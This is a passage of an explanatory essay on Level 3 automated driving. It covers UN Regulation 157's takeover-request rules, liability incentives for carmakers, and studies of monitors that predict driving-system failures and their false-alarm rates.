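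The second half of that argument is open to dispute. *Survey and synthesis of state of the art in driver monitoring* (2021) classifies a car that asks the driver to take over, waits and then parks itself as Level 4. This label matters because a driver could reasonably go to sleep if the system doesn't need an answer, but should stay awake if answering would make the outcome safer, even if the car can stop by itself.

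Inagaki (2018), in *SAE J3016 の自動運転レベル定義の不備を解消するには*, proposed two ways to fix SAE's definitions of automation levels. SAE could bring back the 2014 edition's "High Automation" level, in which the system kept control if the driver did not answer, and place it between Levels 3 and 4. Or it could rewrite Level 3 so that the system brings the car to a minimal risk condition, such as a stop, whenever a request goes unanswered.

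SAE has partly answered the criticism. Under the 2021 edition, a Level 3 car may sometimes stop itself without becoming a Level 4 car. That edition also describes a separate vehicle function that stops the car in its path if the driver keeps ignoring a request. But it requires neither for Level 3, and the one-line description in the 2026 edition mentions only the person's duty to drive. SAE's levels are a taxonomy, though, so such a requirement would be out of place in them.

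Researchers now often assume that the car will stop itself if the driver does not take over. *Simulation-based Testing of Foreseeable Misuse by the Driver* (Patel, 2025) describes a car that then continues with reduced functions, keeps to its lane and stops at the side of the road. The UN rule for Level 3 cars requires a minimal risk manoeuvre.

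## The UN rule for Level 3 cars

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires a car to stop if the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, the design that came out best in Inagaki and Sheridan's comparison. The regulation covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed on a motorway while the driver does something else. Its current version took effect in January 2023 and raised the maximum speed from 60 to 130 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a web page that tracks amendments, lists four later supplements on matters such as lane changes and electromagnetic interference. Judging by their summaries, none changes the timing of takeover requests.

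### Limits that settle most doubts in advance

The system may drive only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. Before the driver can switch it on, the weather and the road must suit the system, its self-check must find no fault that affects safety, and its data recorder must be working. The driver must be in the seat, belted and available to take over. If any of these conditions lapses during the journey, the car must normally make a takeover request at once.

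In the cost model, the car estimates p, the chance that the system fails, in every scene and compares it with a threshold. The regulation replaces much of this with a check of conditions. If the maker has declared that the system can't drive in heavy rain, the car asks the driver to take over when heavy rain starts, even if the system would probably have handled it safely. Engineers can then spend months testing the system to estimate p once for each kind of road and weather, instead of leaving the car to estimate it in seconds. But many requests are false alarms, because the car must ask whenever it meets a declared condition, including when it could have kept driving safely.

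The regulation also ties the car's speed to how far ahead its sensors can reliably detect a target. The next table gives the minimum range at three speeds. The last column assumes that the driver never responds and that the car starts braking at 4 m/s² after ten seconds. That is the hardest braking the car should normally use for such a stop.

| Speed (km/h) | Minimum detection range (m) | Time to cover that range (s) | Distance covered in 10 seconds (m) | Distance from request to standstill (m) |
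|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 46 | 2.8 | 167 | 201 |
| 95 | 82.5 | 3.1 | 264 | 351 |
| 130 | 150 | 4.2 | 361 | 524 |

In ten seconds at 130 km/h, a car travels more than twice its minimum detection range. The driver may not take over in time to deal with an obstacle that the sensors have only just detected, so the system must be able to stop by itself behind a stationary vehicle or in a blocked lane. Braking at 5 m/s² from 130 km/h takes 130 metres, so if the system detects an obstacle at the minimum range, it has about half a second before it must brake.

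These requirements did not apply to the Xiaomi that crashed at Tongling, because it had only a Level 2 system. It was travelling at 116 km/h. If its cameras were reliable only up to 60 metres, as an industry insider suggested, the UN rule would have limited a Level 3 system with the same cameras to 80 km/h.

### From the request to the stop

A planned event is one that the system knows about in advance, such as the motorway exit on the driver's route. Automated driving will certainly end there, so the car doesn't have to decide whether to ask the driver to take over. It has to ask early enough to stop before the exit even if the driver doesn't respond, which at 130 km/h means at least 524 metres before it.

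An unplanned event is one that the system could have no information about in advance. The regulation's examples include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings, an approaching emergency vehicle and a load falling from a lorry. The car must ask the driver to take over as soon as it detects such an event, or any failure that stops the system from meeting the regulation's requirements.

| Time since the request | What the car does |
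|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Shows a visual signal, with a sound or a vibration; turns off films and games on its built-in screens; keeps driving |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Makes the warning more urgent and adds a vibration if it is moving |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | If the driver has not taken over, turns on the hazard lights and starts a minimal risk manoeuvre |
| After the stop | Switches the system off until the driver next restarts the car |

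While the car waits for the driver to respond, it may slow down but may not stop unless the situation requires it, for example because something is blocking the lane. The system must therefore keep driving safely for at least ten seconds, whether or not it can see that far ahead. A system that drives faster than 60 km/h must also be able to change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre, so that it can reach a hard shoulder if there is one.

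The driver can take over by steering, or by braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel. Taking hold of the wheel is also enough if the car confirms that the driver is attentive, for example by detecting that they are looking at the road. After the takeover, the car may not automatically switch to a Level 2 function that keeps steering or controlling the speed, because the driver might believe that the car was still driving itself when it was only assisting.

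The car must also check that the driver is available to take over. It looks for signs such as blinking or deliberate head movements, and at least two of these must have confirmed the driver's availability in the last 30 seconds. If they haven't, the car gives a warning, followed by a takeover request within 15 seconds. If the car took the longest intervals allowed and then stopped as early as permitted, it would begin to stop about 55 seconds after the driver fell asleep. These checks keep q, the chance that the driver takes over in time, from falling sharply without being detected on a long, uneventful journey.

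### Severe failures and imminent collisions

After a severe failure, the car may skip the ten seconds and begin its minimal risk manoeuvre immediately. The failure may be in the vehicle, such as a loss of power, faulty brakes or a burst tyre, or in an essential part of the automated system, such as an electronic control unit. The loss of a single sensor doesn't qualify unless something else also threatens safe driving, so a car that loses one camera must keep driving on its remaining sensors while it asks the driver to take over. The maker must declare in advance which failures lead to an immediate stop.

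A collision counts as imminent if the car can't avoid it by braking at less than 5 m/s². The system must then brake as hard as necessary, or swerve if appropriate, without waiting for the driver. It may delay a handover until the danger has passed, and afterwards it carries on driving.

These requirements rule out both Uber's one-second delay before braking and the last-second release of control in the Tesla crashes. The system isn't allowed to switch itself off just because it can't fully avoid a collision.

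### The doubt that remains

The regulation requires the car to request a takeover "upon detection" of an unplanned event, but doesn't define how sure the car must be before an event counts as detected. Suppose the cameras pick up orange shapes 400 metres ahead, and the software estimates a 5% chance that they are cones closing the lane. The car will drive on if its maker requires 50% confidence, but will ask the driver to take over if the maker requires 1%. The maker still chooses a threshold, but now sets it in the perception software. The maker must also declare the types of situation that lead to a request, but that list doesn't include probabilities.

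The definition of an unplanned event adds to the ambiguity, because it describes a situation that is unknown in advance but "assumed as very likely in happening". This could mean a kind of event that every car will meet eventually, or one that this car predicts it is about to meet. Neither reading gives the car a number to compare with p.

A request made in doubt is also hard to undo, because it ends only when the driver takes over or the minimal risk manoeuvre begins. If it becomes clear at 200 metres that the cones are on the hard shoulder, the driver still has to take over. Otherwise the car stops on the motorway unnecessarily, and the system stays off until the next restart. This gives makers a good reason to wait for better evidence before treating something as detected, as in the earlier example with two moments to ask.

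A preliminary warning would suit the driver approaching those cones, but the regulation's sequence of signals doesn't include one for the system's uncertainty about its own competence. The car can slow down instead. The regulation lists lower speed as one response to poor visibility, and slowing down also helps with distant, blurry objects because it gives the system more time to identify them and shortens the car's stopping distance.

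Slowing down helps less when a system is confidently wrong. A car can be on a permitted road, in permitted weather, with every sensor working, and still misread what is in front of it, as Uber's car did inside the domain Uber had set. Under the regulation, a single malfunction of perception should not create a hazard, and the maker must show how its design prevents this. The regulation also requires the system to match a competent and careful human driver in situations without a more specific standard. An approval authority checks the whole design against these requirements before the car goes on sale, but the requirements don't give the car a way to recognise its own mistake on the road.

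### Mercedes Drive Pilot

Level 3 systems have been permitted only in narrow conditions. S&P Global, a market research company, reported in April 2026 that Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot and BMW's Personal Pilot had worked only in good weather, on approved German motorways and at up to 60 km/h. Mercedes later raised Drive Pilot's limit in Germany to 95 km/h. Such systems needed lidar, radar, cameras and weather data, and cost customers €6,000 to €7,000.

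Regulation 157 requires Drive Pilot to keep driving for at least ten seconds after an ordinary request to take over before it stops for a driver who has not responded. At its top speed, the car travels 264 metres in ten seconds.

Drive Pilot's competence is rarely in doubt within its limits. Traffic on a dry motorway at 60 km/h is slow and fairly orderly, and a crash at that speed usually does less damage than one at 130 km/h. Most difficult situations are outside the limits, where the system has to hand over even if it could have coped. According to S&P Global, customers were disappointed by how often early Level 3 systems deactivated.

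### Driving assessors in Dutch traffic jams

Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues studied takeover requests modelled on Regulation 157 in real traffic (*How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*). Their eight participants were assessors from the Dutch licensing authority, who train future driving examiners. Each sat in the back of a Renault Espace, at a dummy steering wheel, facing a screen with a live view of the road. A professional driver, hidden behind a partition, did all the driving. Participants could look away from the road while the simulated system was on, and took over by pressing two buttons.

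An experimenter triggered the requests with a concealed keyboard, for example before tunnels and roadworks, when a motorcycle appeared, or at random. The tablet turned orange for a non-urgent request and red for an urgent one. The participants received 54 orange and 34 red requests in sessions that averaged 73 minutes, or roughly one request every seven minutes. Four of the red requests were orange requests that had become urgent. The rate can't be used to predict how often a real car would ask, because the experimenters interpreted their instructions differently.

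The assessors also took over 43 times without a request, which was about a third of all takeovers. Often they thought the car was leaving too large a gap or holding up other traffic. A designer who counts every takeover as a sign that the system was about to fail would misread such cases.

When a request did come, the assessors first checked their mirrors and then looked for the reason. Some were confused when they couldn't see one. One wondered whether a passing motorcyclist had caused the request, and another asked himself what he had done wrong. Requests caused by the system's uncertainty would often have this problem, because the driver may look up and see an ordinary road.

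Most of the assessors never really stopped watching the road, although one briefly checked his phone. Bazilinskyy and colleagues conclude that the assessors treated a Level 3 car much like a Level 2 one. That may be sensible when takeover requests come every few minutes, because looking up repeatedly may take more effort than watching throughout. But a driver who watches the road constantly gains little from paying for Level 3.

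Ordinary drivers would probably relax more than the participants, who were professionals and had to describe their thoughts aloud, which tends to keep people alert. One participant attributed his vigilance to his job. The researchers used a large language model to sort the transcripts into themes. Other models gave broadly similar results, but that is weak evidence that no themes were missed. Because the participants never controlled the car, the study can't show how safely people drive after a takeover, the quantity (h) that matters most in the cost model. The researchers cite a 2024 road study by Pipkorn and colleagues, in which drivers needed at least 15 seconds before they watched the road ahead as much as in normal driving, longer than the ten seconds in the regulation.

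### Who answers for a crash

Regulation 157 covers the approval of cars and leaves liability to national law. In Germany, the Road Traffic Act lets the driver turn away from the road while the system is on, as long as they stay alert enough to respond. A driver who uses the system as intended is generally not at fault if the system causes a crash. After a request, or once it is obvious that the system can no longer be used as intended, the driver must take over without delay and may be liable for failing to do so. After the takeover, the driver is responsible for their mistakes as in any other car. In all these cases, a victim can also claim from the car's registered keeper, who is liable regardless of fault and must be insured. The insurer can try to recover the money from the maker if the system was defective.

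In Britain, the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes the system as performing the driving task "instead of the driver". On the same principle, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government plans to implement fully in 2027, protects the person behind the wheel from prosecution for how the car drives itself. When the car asks them to take over, they become responsible again once they do so or the time allowed runs out. The company behind the system is accountable to the regulator for how the car drives itself. An Act of 2018 requires the insurer to compensate the victims of a crash that a self-driving car causes, and lets it recover the money from whoever was responsible.

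S&P Global says more simply that the maker is liable at Level 3 and above. This describes the commercial risk fairly but oversimplifies the law, since an insurer usually pays first in both countries. The law is less settled in the United States, where Reuters called it murky in a February 2026 report published on TimesLIVE, citing a law journal article.

### How liability can distort the threshold

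Suppose, as a simplification, that the maker pays for every crash that happens while the system is driving and for none that happens after the driver takes over. Silence then costs the maker pC, where C is the cost of a crash. A request costs it

r + (1 − q)pC,

where r is the cost of the interruption. The term qhC, for crashes by drivers who have just taken over, has disappeared because somebody else pays for them. The maker does better to ask when

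p > r/(qC),

whereas the full rule was p > h + r/(qC).

With the earlier illustrative figures for ten seconds' notice (r = 1, C = 10,000, q = 0.9 and h = 0.002), the threshold falls from about 0.0021 to 0.00011. About one in 470 requests made at the full threshold comes before a real failure, compared with one in 9,000 at the maker's threshold.

For a car with p = 0.001, staying silent has an expected cost of 10, all of which falls on the maker. If the car asks the driver to take over, the maker's cost drops to 2, but crashes by drivers who have just taken over add 18, so the total rises to 20. The maker can describe the request as a precaution, even though it saves the maker 8 and raises the total cost by 10.

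The compulsory stop reduces this distortion. If an unanswered request ends in a stop that costs 50 on average, and the maker bears that cost, asking costs the maker 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 6. Its threshold is then 0.0006, while the right threshold, which also counts crashes after takeover, is 0.0024. The maker still asks too readily, but its threshold is now a quarter of the right one instead of about a nineteenth.

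Customers also discourage makers from requesting too many takeovers, because a maker whose cars constantly interrupt people will lose sales. The calculation set the cost of a request at only 1. In the version without a stop, each request would have to cost the maker 19 in lost business to bring its threshold back to 0.0021. That is plausible for a product whose appeal is that the driver can do something else. However, buyers notice annoying requests much more readily than a slightly higher risk of crashing after a takeover, so their complaints could happen to correct the number of requests without giving makers a reason to care about h.

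Courts could deal with h more directly by treating an unnecessary or badly timed request as a defect. If the maker expected to pay for half of the crashes that follow a takeover, its threshold would rise to about 0.0011. Regulation 157 gives such claims some support, since it requires that a request endanger no one and leave enough time for a safe handover. To give the maker a reason to care how well people drive after a takeover, a legislator could also hold it responsible for a fixed period, such as the 25 to 30 seconds that drivers may need to regain stable control.

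Evidence for such a claim would come partly from the data recorder. It has to store the time of each request and its general cause, such as a planned event, an unplanned event or a system failure. It also records when and how the driver took over. The times need to be accurate only to within a second, which would have been too coarse to show whether the driver at Tongling had two seconds or four. The recorder doesn't have to store the system's estimate of p, so a court could see that the car asked because of an unplanned event, but not whether the estimated chance of failure was 50% or 0.01%.

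Liability has the opposite effect at Level 2, where the driver is responsible throughout and the maker saves little by preventing a crash. If the maker paid for 1% of all crashes, whether or not it had warned the driver, the same figures would put its threshold at about 0.013, six times too high. A company that sells both kinds of system might therefore ask drivers to take over too often at Level 3 and warn them too rarely at Level 2. Whether real makers do this is unknown. Early Level 3 cars made frequent requests, which fits the argument, but the narrow conditions in which they were allowed to drive themselves explain this just as well.

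### Where Level 3 stands in late 2026

The German carmakers that pioneered Level 3 systems are cutting back on them. BMW is dropping Personal Pilot from this year's revised 7 Series, and S&P Global expected Mercedes to drop Drive Pilot from the revised S-Class and EQS. Stellantis, which owns Peugeot and Jeep, shelved its programme in 2025. Even where Regulation 157 applies, national law must permit the use of Level 3 systems. S&P Global says few countries have passed such laws, and names only Croatia, the Czech Republic and Germany.

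The makers gave mostly commercial reasons. BMW's head of development said in March 2026 that demand was still too low for Level 3 to make a profit. According to TimesLIVE, Mercedes, the only company to have sold Level 3 in the United States, halted its programme because the limits on speed, conditions and location had reduced demand. It plans to return with a better system in a few years. Stellantis cited high costs, technical difficulty and weak interest from customers. TimesLIVE also reports an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that a motorway Level 3 system costs up to $1.5 billion to develop, about twice as much as a Level 2 system that also works in cities.

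Some executives and outside experts argue instead that passing control back and forth between a car and a person is unworkable or unsafe. None of the three companies gave that as its reason, so the commercial failure doesn't show that the critics are right. The two explanations do overlap, because frequent takeover requests make the product less useful. S&P Global thinks the early systems worked technically. But they sold in small numbers and drove slowly, so a clean record would be weak evidence that handovers are safe at 130 km/h.

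Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, raised a more specific objection in comments to TimesLIVE. He said a Level 3 car must recognise that it needs help, warn the driver and keep driving for at least six seconds, and probably much longer, until the driver takes over. He would rather see Level 4 cars that work in enough conditions to be useful. Regulation 157 already brings Level 3 cars partway to Level 4, since it requires them to handle a blocked lane by themselves and to stop if the driver doesn't respond. The better a car does both, the less it needs a driver who is ready to take over, and the weaker the case for choosing Level 3 over Level 4.

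Other companies are still going ahead. Ford plans to offer affordable electric cars with a system that lets drivers look away from the road, starting in 2028, and General Motors and Honda have announced plans too. China cleared a car with Level 3 capability for the first time in December 2025. Carscoops' *Volkswagen's Level 3 Debuts On Two Cars The West Will Never See* reports that Volkswagen intends to put Level 3 in customers' cars there in the second half of 2027. However, S&P Global notes that China prohibits hands-free driving even at Level 3.

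In June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems, including fully driverless ones. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that they were expected to take effect about a month later. Makers will have to show that their systems drive at least as well as a competent human, run an audited safety management system, and monitor and report how their cars perform on the road. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the rules a beginning and not a final validation of the technology.

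One of the new texts is Regulation 185. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), the drafts rely less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on a safety case, a documented argument by the maker that its system is safe enough. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) describes a proposal to exempt lane keeping systems from Regulation 157 if they have approval under the new rule. A maker that took this route could use its safety case to justify the level of doubt at which its car asks the driver to take over. An honest justification would need figures for how often the system fails and how often drivers crash after taking over.

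## Predicting failures from driving data, and the false alarms that result

A safety case can give an average failure rate for each kind of road. To decide when to ask the driver to take over, the car also needs to estimate p, the chance that the system will fail in the scene ahead. Researchers have spent about a decade building failure monitors, programs that run alongside the driving system and produce a score that should rise before the system fails.

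### Disagreement, unfamiliar scenes and learned failures

One way to estimate p is to train several copies of the driving network from different random starting points and compare their outputs for the same camera image. The copies should agree if the training data was enough to determine how to steer in such a scene, and will probably differ if it wasn't.

Running several networks at once takes a lot of computation, so Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, approximated the method with one network. They passed each image through it 128 times, randomly switching off a few of its units each time, and compared the steering angles. Their most promising measure was mutual information, which is the uncertainty of the average answer minus the average uncertainty of the separate answers.

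Suppose the network has to pass an obstacle on the left or the right. If half of the runs give left with certainty and half give right, their average is an even split, which has one bit of uncertainty. The separate runs have none, so the mutual information, which is the difference, is one bit. If every run gives even odds, the average is the same but the mutual information is zero. Disagreement between runs suggests a gap in the training data, while even odds in every run suggest an ambiguous image, which may clear up as the car gets closer. Michelmore and colleagues found that mutual information changed significantly up to five seconds before crashes in a simulator at about 24 km/h, but they called these results preliminary.

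Other monitors measure how unusual the scene is, without using the steering decision. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and colleagues, 2019) describes one called SelfOracle. It sounded an alarm when camera images differed too much from those of normal driving, and it detected signs of trouble up to about six seconds ahead. But the images on the test tracks became stranger gradually, which favoured early detection. On a real road, a hazard such as an overturned lorry may appear suddenly.

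A monitor can also learn from examples of failure. In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) trained one network to drive from video recorded in Switzerland, and another to predict when the first would depart from the human driver's actions. They trained the two on separate recordings, because a network makes too few mistakes on its own training data to show how it will fail on new data. In their loosest definition, a failure was a gap of at least 10 degrees in steering or 5 km/h in speed at any time in the next two seconds.

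They then let the human drive for the 10% of the time that the predictor rated most dangerous. Compared with handovers at regular intervals, this improved safety by 52.5%, but by only 6.9% under the strictest definition of failure. The predictor also beat a method that, like Michelmore's, switched off units at random. However, the driving network failed most often at junctions, partly because it wasn't given the route, so some of its "failures" were places where the human turned and the network had no information indicating that it should.

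### What newer monitors use

Later researchers used real disengagements. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) describes work by Kuhn and colleagues in 2020 and 2021 that predicted disengagements from the vehicle's state and the number of objects it had detected, or from its recent planned paths. Other recent monitors combine several signals, such as how unfamiliar the scene is and how uncertain the planner is.

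Advani, Hogale and Kumar compared old and new failure monitors on VAD, a network that plans a car's path directly from camera images. They counted a planned path as a failure if it averaged more than two metres from the human driver's path over three seconds, or if it would have caused a collision that the human's path avoided. The next table gives each monitor's AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen failure higher than a randomly chosen success. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

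| What the monitor uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| How unfamiliar the front camera images are | 0.500 |
| How unfamiliar the system's overhead view of the scene is | 0.526 |
| Training on failures, with the planner's internal signals | 0.844 |
| Training on failures, with the car's motion, the route command and the planned path | 0.900 |
| Training on failures, with all of these signals | 0.890 |

Detecting unfamiliar scenes was almost useless for this planner. It worked better on a second network, which maps the lanes around the car, where it scored up to 0.729. Monitors trained on that network's failures scored up to 0.825. For both networks, the best monitor needed no access to internal signals, so a regulator or supplier could build one.

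These scores somewhat overstate how well the monitors predict failures. By this definition, VAD failed in 31% of the test frames, and merely driving more slowly than the human had could count as a failure. When Advani and colleagues instead tested how well the monitors predicted which plans would pass within a metre of another road user, none scored much above 0.70. For plans that ended up pointing in the wrong direction, the route command alone scored 0.795, because most such errors happen in turns. Among sharp turns, every monitor was close to chance at predicting which would go wrong. The monitors had learned that turns are difficult, which an engineer could have written into the operational design domain.

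### BATON: predicting takeovers in everyday driving

For *BATON*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 204.9 hours of everyday driving data from 173 volunteers whose cars had Level 2 assistance. Nearly all the takeovers came from cars running openpilot, open-source driving software that works with a device on the windscreen. The device recorded the road, the driver and the car's controls.

The researchers trained models to predict from five seconds of driving data whether the driver would take over in the next three seconds. They tested the models on recordings of 20 drivers who were not in the training data. These drivers took over 217 times in about 16 hours, or about once every four and a half minutes. Across the whole dataset, drivers started at least 92% of takeovers themselves.

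The best model caught 28% of the takeovers when the threshold was set to allow one false alarm an hour. But its inputs included the brake, accelerator and steering signals, so it was largely detecting takeovers that had already begun. The researchers then removed those signals and used only recordings that ended at least a second before the driver acted. The best model now caught 2 of 92 takeovers, or 2.2%. Adding video, tracking the driver's posture and extending the recordings to a minute barely helped.

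Wang and colleagues conclude that the recordings contain little information about when a driver is about to act. That seems right, since a driver may take over to leave the motorway or because the car feels too slow, and neither reason necessarily shows in the recordings beforehand. Failures of the driving system may still be easier to predict.

The driving model in openpilot estimates the chance of a disengagement. The researchers compared it with one of their models on the five test drives where they could recover its estimates. They used AUPRC, which is roughly the average share of alerts that are correct as the threshold is loosened to catch more takeovers. The openpilot estimate scored 0.293, their model 0.771 and guessing 0.122. Part of the gap is probably because their model had signals about the driver's hands and feet. When the researchers hid those signals, only three takeovers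 remained, too few for a fair comparison.

Their models scored 0.72 for takeovers that ended only the steering assistance, but 0.05 for those that ended steering and speed control together, which the researchers consider the most important for safety.

### Predicting takeovers behind another vehicle

Two of the BATON researchers, Wang and Zhou, used separate recordings for a narrower study, *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026). They tried to predict whether driving assistance would disengage within three seconds when a car was catching up with a vehicle ahead.

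The researchers first modelled how people brake, using 822 recordings of drivers who had just taken over. For each moment before a disengagement, they simulated what such a driver would have done over the previous second. They then compared the recorded and simulated values of "looming", which is the closing speed divided by the gap. A car closing at 5 m/s on a vehicle 50 metres ahead has a looming of 0.1 per second. Each 0.01 by which the recorded value exceeded the simulated one was associated with about 20% higher odds of disengagement in the next quarter of a second. Simpler measurements provided most of the predictive power, and adding this comparison raised the AUROC only from 0.756 to 0.765.

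The sample had 308 disengagements and 1,268 comparison episodes in which assistance stayed on.

| Target for false alarms | False alarms observed | Disengagements caught | Caught at least 1 second ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.3% | 33.1% | 19.8% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 48.0% | 29.2% |
| 10% | 11.6% | 57.8% | 38.3% |

These percentages are shares of episodes, not rates per hour. If a car caught up with another vehicle 60 times an hour, false alarms in 2.3% of those episodes would mean about 1.4 an hour. The true number of episodes per hour is unknown, and Wang and Zhou caution that only continuous recordings could give an hourly rate. They also selected the two kinds of episode by different rules, which may have made the two kinds easier to tell apart.

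Even so, without using the driver's inputs, the model did much better than BATON's, perhaps because a shrinking gap is a visible reason to take over. But at the 2% target, the median alert came only one second before disengagement, less time than most drivers in simulator experiments needed to respond.

### Why a takeover is a poor substitute for a failure

Both studies predict when a person takes over, but the car has to predict when the system would fail without a takeover. Of the 16,446 takeovers that Wang and Zhou collected, 60% were for turns, lane changes, or stops at traffic lights and signs. They excluded these, but it was not always clear which takeovers belonged in this group. When their team relabelled a sample of 325 clips without seeing the first labels, only 79% of the labels matched.

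Many of the remaining takeovers may also have been unnecessary, as some of the Dutch assessors' takeovers were, but nobody can check afterwards. A monitor trained on takeovers will therefore partly learn drivers' habits, as will any system that learns to judge its own competence from human feedback.

The opposite error is more dangerous. If the system fails while the driver is looking at a phone, the driver may not take over. In Tempe, the operator took control 0.02 seconds before impact, so a program trained to predict takeovers would have learned almost nothing from the previous five seconds. Takeover data covers the failures that attentive drivers notice and leaves out the ones that a car most needs to predict if it lets drivers look away.

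Better labels are possible. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 takeovers with signs of danger, such as very hard braking. In 97 of them, a vehicle clearly visible in the video was missing from the car's own record, appeared in it late, or was recorded with the wrong position or speed. Those cases are much closer to failures of the system, although the recordings can't show which part was at fault or whether a crash would have followed. Replaying them in simulation without the driver's action could help if the simulation reproduces the system's mistake.

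### How many alerts are real

Suppose a system fails once in every 100 hours, and a monitor does as well at predicting failures as BATON's best model did at predicting takeovers, catching 28% of them with one false alarm an hour. In 100 hours, the monitor would give 100 false alarms and, on average, 0.28 correct alerts, so about one alert in 358 would be correct.

| Failures caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
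|---|---|---|
| 28% | 1 an hour | 1 in 358 |
| 56% | 1 an hour | 1 in 180 |
| 100% | 1 an hour | 1 in 101 |
| 28% | 1 in 10 hours | 1 in 37 |
| 28% | 1 in 100 hours | 1 in 4.6 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 hours | 1 in 2 |

Catching every failure would raise the share of alerts that are real less than fourfold, while cutting false alarms to a tenth would raise it nearly tenfold. A stricter threshold usually catches fewer failures, but the loss can be small. When the BATON researchers halved the false alarms, the share of takeovers caught fell only from 28.1% to 26.7%. By the same arithmetic, one alert in 188 would then be real.

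This calculation favors the monitor because it counts only the alerts that no takeover followed. BATON's model also gave about 3.8 alerts an hour before takeovers. If drivers made nearly all of those takeovers to turn or out of personal preference, only about one alert in 1,700 would come before a real failure. Most of the extra alerts would reach drivers who were already acting, so they would do less harm than an alarm that interrupts a driver watching a film.

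In *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-Centred Collision-Warning Systems* (1997), Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba argued that because collisions are so rare, even a very accurate detector gives mostly false alarms. They concluded that designers should consider how likely an alarm is to be real as well as how many collisions the detector catches. By the same reasoning, improving the driving system makes its alerts less believable. If failures fell to one in 1,000 hours and the monitor stayed the same, only about one alert in 3,600 would be real.

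A request can be worthwhile even when few alerts are real. If one alert in 358 is real, p is 0.0028. With the illustrative figures used earlier and ten seconds' notice, asking is better than never asking when p is above 0.0021, so the request would be worthwhile. But BATON's model predicts only three seconds ahead, and the earlier figures for that much notice raise the threshold to 0.05 + 1/5,000, or about one in 20. A monitor that caught 28% of failures would reach that level only if it gave no more than one false alarm in about 19 hours. More false alarms could be acceptable for a preliminary warning, because it doesn't put a startled driver in control.

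### How drivers respond to false alarms

The calculation treats q, the chance that the driver takes over in time, as fixed, but in laboratory experiments people respond less when alarms are often false. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, gave students alarms of which a quarter, half or three-quarters were true. About nine in ten participants responded at roughly the rate at which the alarms were true. This result doesn't justify predicting that a driver whose life is at stake would respond to only one alarm in 358, but it suggests that some requests would go unanswered.

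This loss can be divided among the needless requests that cause it. The driver receives 357 needless requests for each real one. Suppose that these lower q, the share of drivers who respond with ten seconds' notice, from 0.9 to 0.8 by the time the real one comes. The extra tenth who don't respond add 998 units to the expected loss from the real request, or 2.8 for each needless one, on top of the 1 unit for annoyance. The threshold for asking rises only from 0.0021 to about 0.0025, so asking at 0.0028 (1 in 358) is still worthwhile. If q fell to 0.3, the same calculation would put the threshold at about 0.008, and the monitor's requests would do more harm than good.

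Whether q falls that far seems to depend on the kind of false alarm. *The Influence of Distraction and Driving Context on Driver Response to Imperfect Collision Warning Systems* (Lees and Lee, 2007) compared two kinds in a simulator. Alarms with no apparent cause reduced drivers' trust in the system and their compliance with later warnings, while unnecessary alarms with a visible cause did neither and even encouraged compliance. For example, a driver who hears a warning as a car ahead brakes and then turns off can see what triggered it.

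Air traffic control provides similar evidence from real work. Wickens and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, examined 495 alerts about aircraft on converging paths, of which 45% were false. They found no sign that controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored true ones or responded to them later. But controllers watch the traffic continuously, so they can judge an alert against what they already know, which a Level 3 driver who has been watching a film can't do.

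Requests based on a learned estimate of p are likely to puzzle drivers, like the requests that confused the Dutch assessors. Hecker and colleagues found it hard to tell why their predictor rated some scenes as hazardous, and suggested adding a short explanation, such as "too many roadworks". If the car explains the request and the driver can see the problem too, a needless request may do little lasting damage.

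### Whether the probabilities are right

AUROC and AUPRC measure only how well a monitor ranks dangerous moments above safe ones. Dividing all of the monitor's probabilities by ten would leave both scores unchanged, but could put every probability below the threshold for asking the driver to take over. The cost rule needs calibrated probabilities, which match how often the system fails.

Training often distorts a model's estimates of how likely a failure is. Failures are rare, so engineers commonly give them extra weight or discard some of the uneventful driving. Advani and colleagues gave extra weight to failures in some of their monitors, and the BATON researchers did both. This can help a model learn what failures look like, but it makes failures seem more common than they are.

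A standard correction multiplies the monitor's predicted odds of failure by the true odds and divides the result by the odds in the training data. Suppose a monitor learned from data in which 31% of frames were failures, as in the VAD test, and outputs a failure probability of 50%. If only one frame in 10,000 is a failure on real roads, the corrected probability is about 0.02%. The correction assumes that failures look the same in the training data as on real roads, and it requires the true failure rate, which may never have been measured.

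Even a correction that works on average can hide large errors in rare situations. A system might estimate a 0.1% chance of failure on 10,000 occasions, when the true chance is 0.05% on 9,900 ordinary ones and 5% on 100 strange ones. The tester expects ten failures and will see about ten, so the system appears well calibrated. But its estimate is twice the true risk in ordinary scenes and only a fiftieth of it in strange ones. Because 0.1% is below the earlier break-even point of 0.0045 (0.45%) for asking at once, the system would not ask the driver to take over in any of the strange scenes, where it should.

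A tester who looked at the strange scenes separately would find the error, since about five failures in 100 occasions are far too many for a stated chance of 0.1%. But the tester must first know which scenes to group together. A flooded underpass, a horse on the carriageway and an overturned lorry are all strange, but how the system handles one reveals little about how it would handle the others. Each may appear only once in the test data. Attentive drivers are also especially likely to take over in such scenes, and occasions when they do so don't count.

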